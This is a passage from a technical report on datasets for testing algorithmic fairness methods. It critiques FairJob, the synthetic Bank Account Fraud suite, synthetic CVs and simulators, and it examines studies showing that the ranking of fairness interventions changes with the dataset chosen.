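Removing the proxy from the features reduced the gap by only about 14%, presumably because the other features still carry much of the same information.

They also trained logistic regression with a penalty for treating the two groups differently. A stronger penalty reduced the gap and made the predicted probabilities less accurate. At moderate strengths the utility measures rose slightly, which would suggest that fairness can improve somewhat without reducing utility.

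That slight rise in utility is weak evidence about whether the intervention is harmless, because utility barely separates a trained model from one that ignores the data. The best utility in the table is only 2.8% higher than the dummy model's, and on the weighted measure the trees with the proxy did worse than the dummy. Vladimirova and colleagues attribute the small differences to the rarity of clicks. They also recommend calculating utility only on banners that showed the jobs in random order, to avoid rewarding a model for the effect of position, but those banners make up only 9.9% of the rows.

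### What confidentiality cost

Criteo changed the data to protect its business and its users. It removed the feature names, randomly transformed the values, added noise, and sampled records unevenly to hide its commercial figures. Vladimirova and colleagues found that most correlations between the numerical features became slightly weaker, which may make clicks harder to predict.

Losing the column names probably matters more for fairness research. If a model relies heavily on a column called "num23", nobody outside the company can tell whether it holds something relevant to the job or a stand-in for gender, so researchers can measure a gap but cannot explain it.

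The sampling also hides one of the largest disparities. The public file contains exactly as many rows for women as for men, according to the proxy, but their shares in the original campaign were very different.

| | Share of the advertising population | Share of the job campaign | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 53.6% | 39.2% | 0.73 |
| Men | 46.4% | 60.7% | 1.31 |

Men were about 1.8 times as likely as women to enter the campaign. Even if a model showed senior jobs to men and women at equal rates within the campaign, women would still see far fewer of them. Vladimirova and colleagues deserve credit for publishing these shares, because readers could not detect the problem from the rows alone.

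They conclude that nobody can identify users from the file. One of their arguments is that every combination of the two categorical features describing users appears in at least ten records. But users have about 35 records each on average, so all ten could belong to one person. Hiding what the categories mean and adding noise seem to protect users more.

### Court records from Wisconsin

Vladimirova and colleagues also mention WCLD, a large collection of criminal cases from Wisconsin's circuit courts, as a sign that public data are improving. Its size would help with the shortage of rows in COMPAS.

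Whether court records show that someone reoffended depends partly on where police patrol and whom prosecutors charge, so more rows would not fix the label problem already seen in COMPAS. The results would also describe only one state's courts.

### How the replacements compare

| | Census tasks | US mortgage data | FairJob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic sample | Yes, nationally; some state files are small | Yes, for lenders that must report | Doubtful: uneven sampling and few clicks |
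| Recent data | 2014 to 2018 as released; later years possible | Yes, 2025 | Yes, 2024 |
| Task tied to a real decision | Mostly no | Yes, but the label is the lender's own decision | Yes, but a click is a weak label |
| Sensitive attributes | Age, race and sex | Race, ethnicity and sex | Unverified proxy for gender |
| Main sacrifice | The decision | Repayment and credit scores | Known gender and a realistic sample |

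The census tasks do not meet the third requirement, and FairJob does not meet the fourth and meets the first only in part. The mortgage data come closest to meeting all four, but they meet the third only in part because they lack an outcome against which to judge the decision.

This pattern probably arises because a census bureau can ask millions of people about their race and sex but does not lend money to them or hire them, while a company that makes such decisions often does not know these attributes and has commercial reasons to disguise its records. The mortgage data are an exception because a law requires lenders to record the attributes and report their decisions.

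The census tasks seem the best default for a general comparison of fairness interventions, preferably with several income thresholds and data from a recent year. FairJob suits the narrower purpose of testing methods that have to work without reliable sensitive attributes.

The small-business lending records due from 2028 could eventually provide a second dataset like the mortgage one. The law firm Greenberg Traurig reports that the CFPB gave a reason for starting with fewer lenders, loan products and data points, which was that mortgage reporting had also grown gradually, over several decades. Any expansion would require later rules.

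## Can synthetic data supply what real records cannot?

Each of the newer real datasets lacks something its owners did not have or would not publish, such as repayment outcomes or users' actual gender. Synthetic data, which are generated by a program rather than collected from people, might fill such gaps. Some programs imitate a real dataset so that researchers can publish the imitation in its place. Others, called simulators, follow rules a researcher writes, so the researcher knows exactly what bias the data contain.

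Synthetic data can provide large samples, some privacy and labels known to be correct, but it is much weaker evidence of how large a gap between groups is among real people. In the EU, Article 4a lets organizations process sensitive data to correct bias only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough.

### Building the Bank Account Fraud suite

The Bank Account Fraud suite is a set of six synthetic datasets that Jesus and colleagues released in 2022. It imitates online account applications submitted to a large consumer bank from February to September of an unspecified year. Fraudsters apply under a stolen or invented identity and then quickly spend the credit that comes with the account. Between 0.85% and 1.5% of applications were fraudulent, depending on the month. The bank had screened out few applicants beforehand, so selective labels are probably a smaller problem here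 than in lending data.

They built the suite in these steps:

1. They trained 200 gradient boosted models on the bank's data and pooled the 30 most important features from each of the five best, which gave 43 different features. They cut these to 30 by hand, keeping the ones that were easier to interpret.
2. They added Laplace noise, which consists of random numbers that are usually close to zero, and randomly altered some of the categories.
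3. They grouped age and income into bands, so that the generator never saw exact values.
4. They trained 70 versions of CTGAN, a generative model for tables. One neural network produces artificial rows while another learns to tell them from real ones, and the first improves by fooling the second. CTGAN cannot model time, so they added the month as a column.
5. They sampled 2.5 million rows from a generator and kept one million, chosen so that the number of applications and the fraud rate in each month roughly matched the bank's. They also made sure that no row exactly matched an original one.

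Twenty of the 70 generators could not reproduce the monthly pattern. From the rest, Jesus and colleagues chose the one whose data gave the highest recall when they both trained and tested fraud models on it. Recall, or the true positive rate, is here the share of frauds that a model catches. The table gives the results from their appendix for the anonymized version of that generator.

| Training data | Test data | Recall |
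|---|---|---|
| Bank's | Bank's | 75.4% |
| Generated | Bank's | 62.7% |
| Generated | Generated | 56.0% |
| Bank's | Generated | 37.2% |

The last row suggests that generated fraud differs quite a lot from real fraud, since a model trained on the bank's own cases misses most of the generated ones. The noise explains only a small part of the drop in recall, because it lowered recall on the bank's data by about five points.

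Recall may have fallen mainly because the two best predictors of fraud lost about half of their correlation with it in the generated data, from 0.090 to 0.050 and from 0.089 to 0.037. Jesus and colleagues suggest that it fell because most features became less correlated with fraud, but their own figures show this for only nine of the 25 numerical features. Another 14 became more strongly correlated, and the changes outside the top two were small.

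### Six datasets with different disparities

The suite compares applicants over 50 with those aged 50 or younger. The base dataset roughly keeps the bank's proportions, and each of the five variants changes them in a chosen way.

| Dataset | Younger / older applicants | Fraud rate, younger / older | Other change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 77% / 23% | 0.9% / 1.8% | None |
| Variant I | 90% / 10% | 1.1% / 1.1% | None |
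| Variant II | 50% / 50% | 0.4% / 1.9% | None |
| Variant III | 50% / 50% | 1.1% / 1.1% | Fraud is easier to detect among younger applicants |
| Variant IV | 50% / 50% | 0.3% / 1.7%, then 1.5% / 1.5% | Fraud rates become equal after six months |
| Variant V | 50% / 50% | 1.1% / 1.1% | As in III, but only for the first six months |

Researchers train on the first six months and test on the last two, so in variants IV and V the model learns from a disparity that is absent from the test data.

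Jesus and colleagues changed group sizes and fraud rates by sampling different numbers of rows from the same generator. Legitimate older applicants should therefore look much the same in the base dataset and in variants I, II and IV. A fixed model with a fixed threshold would wrongly flag about the same share of them in each, so these variants mainly test how a model is affected by training on different proportions of groups and fraud.

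Variants III and V include two artificial columns that separate fraudulent from legitimate applications better for one group than for the other. In the paper's example of how this might arise, people aged 20 to 40 more often use cash machines in dark places, where criminals copy their cards. A column for lighting would then help detect fraud against that age group but not against others.

### Older applicants and false alarms

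Accuracy is almost useless here because fraud is so rare. Jesus and colleagues instead set each model's threshold to flag 5% of legitimate applicants and measure recall. Banks often impose such a limit because a wrongly rejected applicant may go to a competitor.

Fraud is the positive label, so a false positive denies an honest applicant an account. The fairness measure is therefore the lower of the two age groups' false positive rates divided by the higher. A ratio of 1 means that legitimate applicants in both groups face the same risk of rejection.

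Each dataset was used to train 100 configurations of LightGBM, a common implementation of gradient boosted trees. On the base data, the models with the highest recall had a false positive rate for younger applicants that was about 0.3 times the rate for older ones, so they flagged legitimate older applicants more than three times as often. With 23% of applicants over 50 and an overall false positive rate of 5%, that means rejecting about 11% of legitimate older applicants and 3% of legitimate younger ones.

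A likely reason is that fraud is twice as common in the older group. Jesus and colleagues suggest that fraudsters prefer to impersonate older people because banks give older people more credit. A model that treats signs of age as signs of fraud will catch more impostors, but it will also reject more genuine older applicants.

Many models were fairer on variant I, where the two groups have equal fraud rates. Models were about as unfair on variant II as on the base data, which surprised Jesus and colleagues because the groups' fraud rates differ more in variant II. Recall was lower on variant IV than on variant II, and much lower on variant V than on variant III, because patterns from the first six months no longer held in the test period.

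The best models on the base data were not always the best on the variants, especially on IV and V, which is a reason to be wary of choosing a model based on static data. However, Jesus and colleagues did not repeat the training with different random seeds, so some of the changes in ranking may be noise. They also tested no fairness interventions.

### Does the suite meet its authors' own list?

The suite does well on several of the considerations in *Turning the Tables*, but not all of them.

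| Consideration | Bank Account Fraud suite |
|---|---|
| Scale | One million rows per dataset |
| High-impact domain and real origin | A bank's decision to open or refuse an account |
| Dynamics | Eight months in order, but no comparison between years |
| Representation | Applicants to one bank in one country |
| Recency | Year of the applications not stated |
| Protected attributes | Age, income and employment status, but not race or sex |
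| Privacy | Several precautions, but no formal guarantee for the generator |

The dataset's size overstates how much we can learn from it about the bank's customers. If the test months contain 200,000 rows, about 45,000 describe legitimate older applicants, and a false positive rate near 11% has a 95% interval of ±0.3 percentage points. That interval measures how precisely the rows describe the generator, so generating another million rows could narrow it without adding any information about the customers.

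Differential privacy, the usual formal guarantee of privacy, limits how much one person's record can affect what a program publishes. Under a privacy budget of ε, changing one record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε. That factor is about 1.05 for a budget of 0.05, 2.7 for a budget of 1 and 22,000 for a budget of 10, so smaller budgets protect people better.

Jesus and colleagues tried generators with this guarantee built in, but the data were not useful enough, so they relied on the added noise instead. They define the budget as the inverse of the noise scale and chose a scale of 0.0001. Taken literally, that is a budget of 10,000, which guarantees almost nothing. Removing rows that match an original also requires checking the original records, so even a strong guarantee for the noisy data would not automatically cover the published file. Still, the coarse bands,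 the noise and the decision not to release the generator probably make it hard to identify anyone in practice.

Jesus and colleagues compare real and generated data on recall, distributions and correlations, and the base dataset preserves the twofold difference in fraud rates. But they do not report the ratio of false positive rates on the bank's own data, which is the most important omission for fairness research. They also chose the generator for its recall, so the ratio of 0.3 on the generated data could be higher or lower at the real bank.

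### Does a generated gap match the real one?

Such comparisons are uncommon. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026) found that only two of the seven methods it checked for generating tables had been evaluated for fairness. It recommends training models on synthetic data, testing them on real data and reporting group fairness measures.

In *Beyond Internal Data*, Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) tested CTGAN, the kind of generator behind the fraud suite, by training a decision tree on real data and evaluating it on both real and generated records. On Adult, the true positive rate gaps by race and by sex each differed by about 5 percentage points between the two evaluations. On COMPAS, they differed by 10 points for race and 14 for sex. Errors of this size could hide a serious disparity or make one appear where none exists. The study used CTGAN's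 default settings, so a carefully tuned generator might do better.

Yuan and Wang (2025) found larger discrepancies in *Quantitative Auditing of AI Fairness with Differentially Private Synthetic Data*, which used a privacy budget of 1. They propose that an auditor make a synthetic copy of sensitive records and then discard the originals. The table shows the gaps between women and men for random forest models, with the synthetic results averaged over 100 generated datasets.

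| Dataset | Measure | Real data | Synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Demographic parity difference | 19.3 points | 1.1 points |
| Adult | True positive rate gap | 1.1 points | 3.0 points |
| COMPAS | Demographic parity difference | 13.1 points | 8.1 points |
| COMPAS | True positive rate gap | 1.8 points | 8.3 points |

An auditor who had only the synthetic copy of Adult would conclude that the model nearly satisfies demographic parity, when it is far from doing so.

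Yuan and Wang nevertheless call the synthetic data a good approximation, because the average error across six fairness measures was below 10 points for every model and dataset. That standard is too lenient. For the random forest on Adult, the synthetic data gave an average error of 7.8 points, but reporting a gap of zero on every measure, without using any data, would have given an average error of only 9.2 points.

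The likely cause is that their generator keeps only the strongest relationships that connect all the columns in a tree. For the 15 columns of Adult, that means 14 of the 105 possible pairs. If sex and income are not one of those pairs, their relationship can be reproduced only through other columns and may largely disappear. Yuan and Wang found that explicitly preserving the link between the sensitive attribute and the label made the results more accurate. Anyone generating data for a fairness benchmark should probably preserve that link by default.

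### Adding a missing attribute from another dataset

Ramineni and colleagues used CTGAN only as a comparison for their own method, which is for organizations that never recorded the sensitive attribute. A bank might know its customers' occupations and savings but not their race, while a census shows how race varies with occupation. The method combines the two sources into synthetic customer records with all three attributes.

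The two sources do not show how savings and race are related within an occupation, so the simplest version of the method assumes that they are unrelated. Suppose a bank approves everyone with savings above a certain level. Among nurses, there are equal numbers of white and Black applicants, and 80% of the white applicants and 60% of the Black applicants have enough savings. The synthetic data would give both groups the overall rate of 70%, and the 20-point gap in approval rates among nurses would disappear.

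Ramineni and colleagues tested the idea by splitting Adult, COMPAS and German Credit into two parts that shared one column. The results were often, but not always, closer to the real ones than CTGAN's. On Adult, the error in the gap between men's and women's true positive rates ranged from 3 to 15 points, depending on the shared column and the assumption. Their German Credit data contain 69% men and 31% women, the shares produced by the faulty coding of sex, so agreement with those data on sex is weak evidence that the method works.

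They suggest that future work could calculate the full range of gaps consistent with the two sources. This range would be more useful to an auditor than a single number, because a wide range would show that the audit needs real demographic data.

### Do fairness interventions work on private synthetic data?

Researchers may be able to train models on synthetic data if they keep real data for the test. *Where to Intervene?* (Angelozzi and Arcolezi, 2026) tried this with eight fairness interventions on Adult, COMPAS, the census income data for Utah and a simulated dataset, using 12 privacy budgets from 0.05 to 20. The study mainly used AIM, a generator that measures selected relationships between columns with added noise and then builds records to fit those measurements. It repeated each experiment with 20 random seeds and tested every model on original records not used to fit the generator.

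The table shows how adding an intervention changed the gaps of models trained on private synthetic data.

| Measure | Average change in the gap | Comparisons in which the gap shrank |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity difference | −8.8 points | 74.4% |
| True positive rate gap | −11.9 points | 72.6% |
| Difference in accuracy between groups | +2.0 points | 40.0% |

The interventions usually helped on the first two measures but tended to make accuracy less equal. Post-processing was the most reliable. One good method changes predictions close to the decision threshold, and another changes some predictions at random so that the groups' error rates match. Angelozzi and Arcolezi think post-processing works well because it acts on the model's predictions and does not have to learn a correction from noisy training data.

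Among the pre-processing methods, reweighting the training records reduced gaps fairly reliably but lowered accuracy somewhat. Replacing the features with a representation that hides group membership brought gaps close to zero but lowered accuracy much more. On COMPAS, this replacement sometimes left only one label in the training data, so no model could learn from it. In-processing methods preserved accuracy but reduced the gaps less.

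The main experiment seemed to favour post-processing by tuning it on real records that the privacy guarantee did not cover. Angelozzi and Arcolezi repeated the test with private tuning data and reached the same conclusion. However, they picked the best method of each kind after seeing the test results, whereas a practitioner has to choose in advance. The figures in the table also come from almost 21,000 comparisons on only four datasets, so their very small p-values are weak evidence of how the methods would do on a fifth.

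### Synthetic CVs for testing hiring tools

Public data is scarcer for hiring than for banking, because CVs are personal and rarely come with sensitive attributes. In *Synthetic CVs To Build and Test Fairness-Aware Hiring Tools*, Saldivar, Gatzioura and Castillo (2025) asked workers and jobseekers in Europe to donate their CVs. They received 1,211, along with the donors' age, gender, religion, disability status and other details.

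They used 948 of these real CVs to build synthetic ones. For a chosen job sector, level of experience and sensitive attribute, their program finds at least 20 matching real CVs, mixes their education and jobs, swaps in institutions from similar donors and adds suitable skills. A research assistant then rated whether each synthetic CV described a plausible career, which left 1,730 of 2,218. People asked to tell real CVs from synthetic ones were right 53% of the time, barely better than guessing.

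A researcher could run a hiring tool on these CVs and compare how often it shortlists each group. However, the minimum of 20 real CVs, which protects the donors, severely limits what the dataset contains. Each CV has only one sensitive attribute, so researchers cannot use the dataset to study older women, for example. Every CV that specifies a religion describes a Christian, and every CV that specifies disability status describes someone without a disability, so the dataset cannot show gaps in shortlisting by religion or disability.

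The available groups are also small, with about 135 CVs each for women and men. If a tool shortlisted 30% of both, the 95% interval for the difference would be about ±11 percentage points. Only about 15 CVs represent LGBTQ+ people, so the interval for a comparison involving them would be wider, at roughly ±24 points.

The dataset also lacks any record of who was hired or who would have done the job well. Unlike the applications in an audit study, the women's and men's CVs are not matched, so a lower ranking for women might not be due to bias. The plausibility check may also distort the data, because it removed unusual careers, such as a web design graduate working as a motorcycle mechanic. Migrants whose qualifications employers do not recognize may have careers like that, and a hiring tool may treat them badly.

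The CVs seem more useful as a first check for large disparities than as the standard benchmark Saldivar and colleagues hope they will become. For now, only researchers at established EU institutions can get them.

### When is a known truth worth more than realism?

A simulator can provide labels known to be correct, which almost no real dataset has. *Bias on Demand*, a 2023 paper reprinted in Joachim Baumann's thesis *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), introduced a widely reusable simulator. Researchers choose how much of each bias to add, for example by making one group's features less accurate or its labels wrong more often. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) adapted the design to generate datasets of 10,000 records, and Angelozzi and Arcolezi used the simulator to create their synthetic dataset.

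Other simulators are modeled more closely on a particular decision. *Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers* (Inácio, Kokkinogenis and colleagues, 2025) simulates a loan application process with adjustable biases between two groups. *FairSelect* (2026) simulates patients based on a model for predicting glaucoma treatment, and adds a specific bias to each dataset to check whether an intervention corrects the bias it targets.

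An invented example shows why this can be more useful than realism. Groups A and B each have 1,000 loan applicants. According to the records, 600 applicants in A and 450 in B would repay. This difference has two possible explanations.

| | Recording errors | Real difference |
|---|---|---|
| Would actually repay, group A | 600 | 600 |
| Would actually repay, group B | 600 | 450 |
| Recorded as repaying, group A | 600 | 600 |
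| Recorded as repaying, group B | 450 | 450 |

Suppose a model approves everyone recorded as repaying, and an intervention then approves 150 more people in group B. If the gap in recorded repayment rates between groups comes from recording errors, all 150 could be good borrowers wrongly recorded as defaulting. If the gap is real, all 150 will default. The recorded labels are the same in both cases, so accuracy on a real dataset could not show whether the intervention helped. In a simulation, the researcher can check each of the 150 against their true outcome.

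Simulation is therefore better for testing whether a method corrects the bias it targets, or how much label bias it can tolerate before it does harm. A researcher could raise the share of wrong labels in group B from 0% to 40% and see where the method stops helping. The student data with two labels allow a similar check on real people, but only for the one amount of bias that the participants showed.

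Realism matters more for questions about size, such as how large the gap is at a particular bank or how much an intervention would reduce accuracy there. Angelozzi and Arcolezi adjusted their simulator's settings until the fairness measures showed strong bias. This is reasonable for a stress test, but the size of the resulting gap depends on the settings they chose, so it isn't evidence of how large the gap is at a real bank.

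A simulator also cannot show whether a real lender's labels were badly recorded or reflect past disadvantage. *ProbLog4Fairness* points out that the two are mathematically equivalent in the *Bias on Demand* model, and combines them into one setting. The person who runs the simulation decides which of the two the numbers represent.

The more serious risk is circularity. A method that assumes one group's labels are wrong at a constant rate will probably do well on data simulated with that kind of error. Researchers can reduce this advantage by letting someone else choose the simulation's settings, or by including cases that violate the method's assumptions, such as errors that are more common among poorer applicants. If a method fails even when its assumptions hold, researchers have little reason to try it on real records.

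## Does the choice of dataset change the conclusions?

Researchers who use a poor benchmark would often reach different conclusions on a better one, because the ranking of fairness interventions changes from one dataset to another. Some of this change, though, comes from small samples and uneven comparisons. None of the studies below tests whether datasets that meet the four requirements better predict how a method performs in use.

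### Seven interventions on 136 scenarios

The broadest test uses FairGround, the collection of 44 tabular datasets. Simson and colleagues paired each dataset with one or more of its sensitive attributes, which gave 136 scenarios, such as Bank Marketing with age. In every scenario, they compared a logistic regression baseline with two pre-processing methods, four in-processing methods and one post-processing method. They ran the baseline and each method on five random splits of the data, training 5,440 models in total.

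They then measured how far each intervention moved the scores from the baseline. One score is the demographic parity difference. Another, which the paper calls the equalized odds difference, is really the true positive rate gap, because its formula covers only true positive rates. Many changes were no larger than 0.01, so popular methods often had almost no effect. When an intervention clearly changed the scores, a smaller gap often came with less accurate predictions.

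No method always did best. Adversarial debiasing, in which a second model is trained to infer a person's group from the first model's predictions, tended to rank well, but its rank varied considerably and it often greatly reduced accuracy. A pre-processing method that learns a new representation of the features also ranked well, but sometimes failed to produce a usable model.

The choice of datasets affects which methods look worth using. On Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, three of the seven methods never ranked best on either fairness measure. On FairGround's 32 openly licensed datasets, every method ranked best at least once on each measure. Part of this difference arises because a method has more chances to rank best on 32 datasets than on three, and some of those top rankings will be luck.

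To find out what drives the differences, Simson and colleagues trained random forests to predict how well each intervention would work from facts about the dataset, such as its size, its missing values and the base rates of its groups. How well the other columns predict the sensitive attribute mattered for every intervention. The difference in base rates between groups mattered a lot for some interventions and hardly at all for others.

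The importance of the first factor makes sense. If income, occupation and the other features were of no use in predicting sex, a model using only those features would give men and women the same distribution of predictions. The demographic parity difference would be near zero, leaving little gap for an intervention to remove. The better the features predict sex, the larger the gap can be. However, the importance scores show only that this factor helps to predict a method's effect, not whether it makes the method work better or worse.

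FairGround probably somewhat understates how stable rankings are, because the order of similar methods will be mostly random on its smallest datasets. Simson and colleagues present their results as illustrative rather than as a definitive ranking.

### One method on three datasets

Legast and colleagues looked at a single in-processing method in more detail. The method has a setting that runs from 0, for no constraint, to 1, for perfect demographic parity. They increased the setting step by step and averaged the results over ten splits of the data.

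| Dataset and sensitive attribute | Effect of tightening the constraint |
|---|---|
| Adult, sex | Gaps generally shrank; accuracy fell at the first step and then hardly changed |
| COMPAS, sex | Gaps grew between settings of 0.1 and 0.7, then shrank as accuracy fell sharply |
| Student Performance, sex | Two of three gaps were near zero at the start, and the constraint never improved them |
| Student Performance, age | The gap in positive predictions was large at the start and shrank even at the lowest setting |

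A researcher who tested the method only on Adult could recommend almost any setting, but testing it only on COMPAS would lead them to warn that moderate settings make the gaps worse.

The choice of sensitive attribute can affect the conclusions as much as the choice of dataset. On Adult and COMPAS, the results for race resembled those for sex. On the student data, however, sex and age led to opposite conclusions about whether the method was useful. The student dataset is small, so the details are uncertain, but the difference between Adult and COMPAS is less likely to be noise.

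### When does post-processing help?

In a study published in September 2026, Narla applied one post-processing method in eight evaluations. Seven covered criminal justice, income, law school, consumer loans, agricultural loans, health care and education, and the eighth used a dataset from FairGround. The method, from the Fairlearn toolkit, sets a separate decision threshold for each group. Narla applied it to two or three models in each evaluation, for a total of 21 combinations of model and data.

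The method reduced the demographic parity difference in 9 of the 14 combinations where the difference had been above 20 points, but increased it in 3 of the 4 where it had been below 5 points. Narla concludes that an organization should measure the difference before deciding whether to intervene.

The five failures among the large gaps were measurement problems. Four came from COMPAS and the census income data, where the test sets included tiny groups. The COMPAS test set had seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. For one model, the reported gap fell from 0.857 (six sevenths) to 0.571 (four sevenths), so changed predictions for two people could account for the whole improvement. After Narla excluded groups with fewer than 30 test records, the method reduced the gap in all six COMPAS and census combinations.

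The fifth failure involved a random forest on the student data. Narla had chosen the thresholds on the same records that were used to train the model. A random forest fits its training records almost perfectly, so thresholds chosen on them may not work for other records.

| Random forest, student data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds chosen on the training records | 23.5 points | 36.3 points |
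| Thresholds chosen on held-out records | 23.5 points | 0.7 points |

Held-out records did not help every model. They led to smaller improvements for logistic regression and gradient boosting in all four cases that Narla checked.

The advice about small gaps rests on much less evidence. The three gaps that grew went from 0.5 to 1.6 points, from 0.9 to 3.1 and from 1.8 to 1.9. A gap of half a point has almost no room to shrink, so even a harmless change to the model would often make it look worse. Two of the three cases come from the agricultural loans, where the attribute treated as sensitive was the type of borrower, such as a partnership or a corporation.

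The eight evaluations are not fully independent either, because two of them use the same law school data. Counting those data once changes the result for large gaps from 9 of 14 to 6 of 11 or 7 of 12, depending on which evaluation one keeps.

On the consumer loans, one model had predicted default 2.8 times as often for the quarter of borrowers with the lowest incomes as for the quarter with the highest. After the intervention, the two rates were almost the same, but only because the model now predicted default for about 40% of borrowers at every income level, when 20% actually defaulted. The fairness constraint may not be the only cause. The original model used a standard threshold, while the intervention chose thresholds to maximize balanced accuracy, which gives the rarer label more weight. Narla did not test the effects of the constraint and the new thresholds separately.

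### The same dataset, prepared in seven ways

In their 2024 study of data practices, Simson and colleagues found that nine papers had prepared Bank Marketing in seven different ways. The papers used two of its four versions. Some used age as the sensitive attribute and others used job or marital status. Those that used age split it into two groups at different cutoffs.

Simson and colleagues trained 13 ordinary models on each of the seven versions and ranked them by performance and by true positive rate gap. They compared the rankings using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The average correlation was 0.75 for performance but only 0.04 for the gap. One model had the second-best gap on one version and the second-worst on another. The fairness rankings were also unstable when they repeated the test with fairness interventions.

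Preparation is one cause, and another is that some of the seven versions use different sensitive attributes. A model that treats old and young clients alike may still treat married and single clients differently, so there is little reason to expect the same ranking. This matters because readers may assume that two papers on "fairness in Bank Marketing" studied the same thing.

Noise is probably a large part of the explanation too. In *FFB*, Han, Chi and colleagues (2023) trained a standard model on Bank Marketing ten times with different splits and random seeds. The gap in true positive rate between age groups averaged 6.2 points, with a standard deviation of 4.9. The 13 models that Simson and colleagues compared differed by only about 10 points from best to worst, so chance could easily reorder many of them. Rankings by demographic parity were more stable, which fits this explanation, because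 that measure uses every client in the test set instead of only those who opened a deposit.

Data preparation does not always matter this much. Narla evaluated the law school data twice, once with race among the model's features and once without. With gradient boosting, the demographic parity difference was 35.1 points in one evaluation and 34.2 in the other, and the intervention cut it to 3.0 and 1.4, respectively. Both evaluations would lead to the same conclusion about the method.

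### What earlier, larger comparisons found

Han and colleagues ran 45,079 experiments to compare in-processing methods. They first checked whether each dataset has a gap large and steady enough to be worth reducing. The table gives the demographic parity difference of a standard model, in percentage points, with the standard deviation over ten runs.

| Dataset | Between the sexes | Between two racial groups |
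|---|---|---|
| Adult | 16.7 ± 0.7 | 12.2 ± 0.7 |
| Census, income | 9.1 ± 0.3 | 9.8 ± 0.4 |
| Census, commuting time | 8.6 ± 0.5 | 9.6 ± 0.7 |
| Census, public health insurance | 2.1 ± 0.6 | 0.5 ± 0.3 |
| Census, employment | 0.6 ± 0.2 | 1.4 ± 0.4 |
| Census, same address | 0.2 ± 0.2 | 0.1 ± 0.2 |

They advise against testing fairness interventions on the last three tasks or on German Credit, whose gap by age was 12.2 points with a standard deviation of 6.0. Adult has a large and steady gap, which makes it a better test in this respect than three of the five census tasks meant to replace it.

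I would not rule out the employment task. Its demographic parity difference between men and women is only 0.6 points, but Han and colleagues report 10.8 points for the same model on their equalized odds measure. A dataset may therefore be suitable for testing interventions that target equalized odds even if it is useless for testing those that target demographic parity.

The size of the gap also depends on the model. Legast and colleagues describe their unconstrained model on Adult as already close to fair on every measure, which is hard to reconcile with a 16.7-point gap between the sexes. Anyone choosing a benchmark for its gap should therefore measure the gap with the model they plan to use.

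Han and colleagues found that a method that penalizes statistical dependence between a model's predictions and the sensitive attribute gave the best overall balance of fairness and performance across their datasets. It did especially well on tabular data but worse on images. They found adversarial debiasing unstable and hard to control, but it tended to rank well on FairGround.

*Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) makes the best case that the choice of dataset matters less than it seems. Cruz and Hardt trained 11,000 models on the five census tasks and a survey of medical spending. For each task and grouping, they tried 20 combinations of models and interventions, with 50 random settings of each. They then post-processed the most accurate model to different levels of equalized odds. In every case, this matched or beat all the other methods, within the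 margin of error.

They argue that two mistakes in earlier comparisons made post-processing look worse than it is. Researchers often required post-processing to equalize error rates exactly while allowing other methods a small gap. They also compared methods built on models of different quality. An invented example shows both mistakes.

| | Accuracy | Equalized odds difference |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 80% | 20 points |
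| Ordinary model, post-processed | 76% | 0 points |
| New fairness method | 79% | 5 points |
| New method's scores, thresholds set only for accuracy | 82% | 22 points |
| New method's scores, post-processed | 79% | 5 points |

The new method's underlying scores were better than the ordinary model's to begin with, which would explain why it seems to save three points of accuracy for a small loss of fairness. The fourth row shows this after the thresholds are reset to remove the effect of the fairness constraint, a step Cruz and Hardt call "unprocessing". In the last row, post-processing those scores to the same 5-point gap does just as well as the new method.

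Theory gives a reason to expect this result. If a model's scores are close to the best possible predictions, choosing thresholds for each group is close to the best way to equalize error rates. Cruz and Hardt suggest that gradient boosting's predictions are close to the best possible on tables like these. They do not test images or text, and the result concerns only equalized odds.

This seems to conflict with FairGround, where no method was best throughout, but the two studies differ. Cruz and Hardt used large datasets and tried many settings of each competing method. FairGround ran each method once per split, used logistic regression as the standard model and included many small datasets. It is also unclear which post-processing method FairGround used. The text describes group-specific thresholds, but an appendix table lists calibrated equalized odds, which is a different method.

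Some of the instability in FairGround may therefore reflect how it ran the comparison. On the other hand, five of the six datasets that Cruz and Hardt used come from a single survey, so the agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between six unrelated datasets would be. They reasonably left out COMPAS and German Credit because of those datasets' known faults, but as a result the study cannot show whether post-processing would also perform best on small or badly labelled data.

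Their winner is also unavailable to many US lenders, which may not ask for the sensitive attribute that group-specific thresholds require.

### Do these results support the four requirements?

These studies show that the choice of dataset affects the conclusions. None of them compares benchmark results with a deployed system, so they do not show that a dataset meeting the four requirements predicts performance in use better than one that fails them. FairGround's random forests do not show this either, because they used a dataset's size and its groups, but not its age or whether its task matches a decision.

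A direct test would need an institution willing to try several interventions on real decisions. Researchers would rank the interventions on benchmarks that meet different numbers of the requirements and see which ranking best matched the results of those decisions. An easier test could use a lender's later records instead of a deployment. For example, researchers could rank interventions on Adult, on public mortgage data and on the lender's own applications from 2022, and compare each ranking with results on its applications from 2025. This test would not show how loan officers react to the predictions or whether the people the lender refused would have repaid.

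The indirect evidence is stronger for some requirements than for others. It is fairly good for having enough people in each group, since two COMPAS defendants could account for an apparent improvement of almost 29 points. It also supports paying attention to label quality, because the student data with two labels showed that biased labels can favour the wrong method. It gives little indication of whether recency matters. The need for sensitive attributes is clear enough without an experiment.

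### The case for keeping old benchmarks

Using the same dataset is not enough to make results comparable across papers. This weakens the argument for keeping Adult and COMPAS so that readers can compare a new method with ten years of earlier results. Han and colleagues compared the accuracy that five earlier papers reported on common datasets and found differences of up to 17 points on Adult and 9 on German Credit. The papers tested different methods, which explains some of the spread, but they also prepared and split the data differently. Rerunning the older method on the same prepared data is safer than copying its published score.

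The other argument, that standard datasets guard against cherry-picking, is serious. Suppose a new method is no better than an old one and has an even chance of beating it on any dataset. It would have a one in eight chance of winning on all three of Adult, COMPAS and German Credit. But a researcher who can choose freely from 44 datasets could expect about 22 wins and easily report three of them.

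However, any agreed list would provide this protection if it were fixed in advance, so the list does not have to include a dataset whose sex column mixes men and women. There is a stronger case for keeping Adult, because its gaps are large and steady and so many earlier results use it.

### A varied collection or data for the application?

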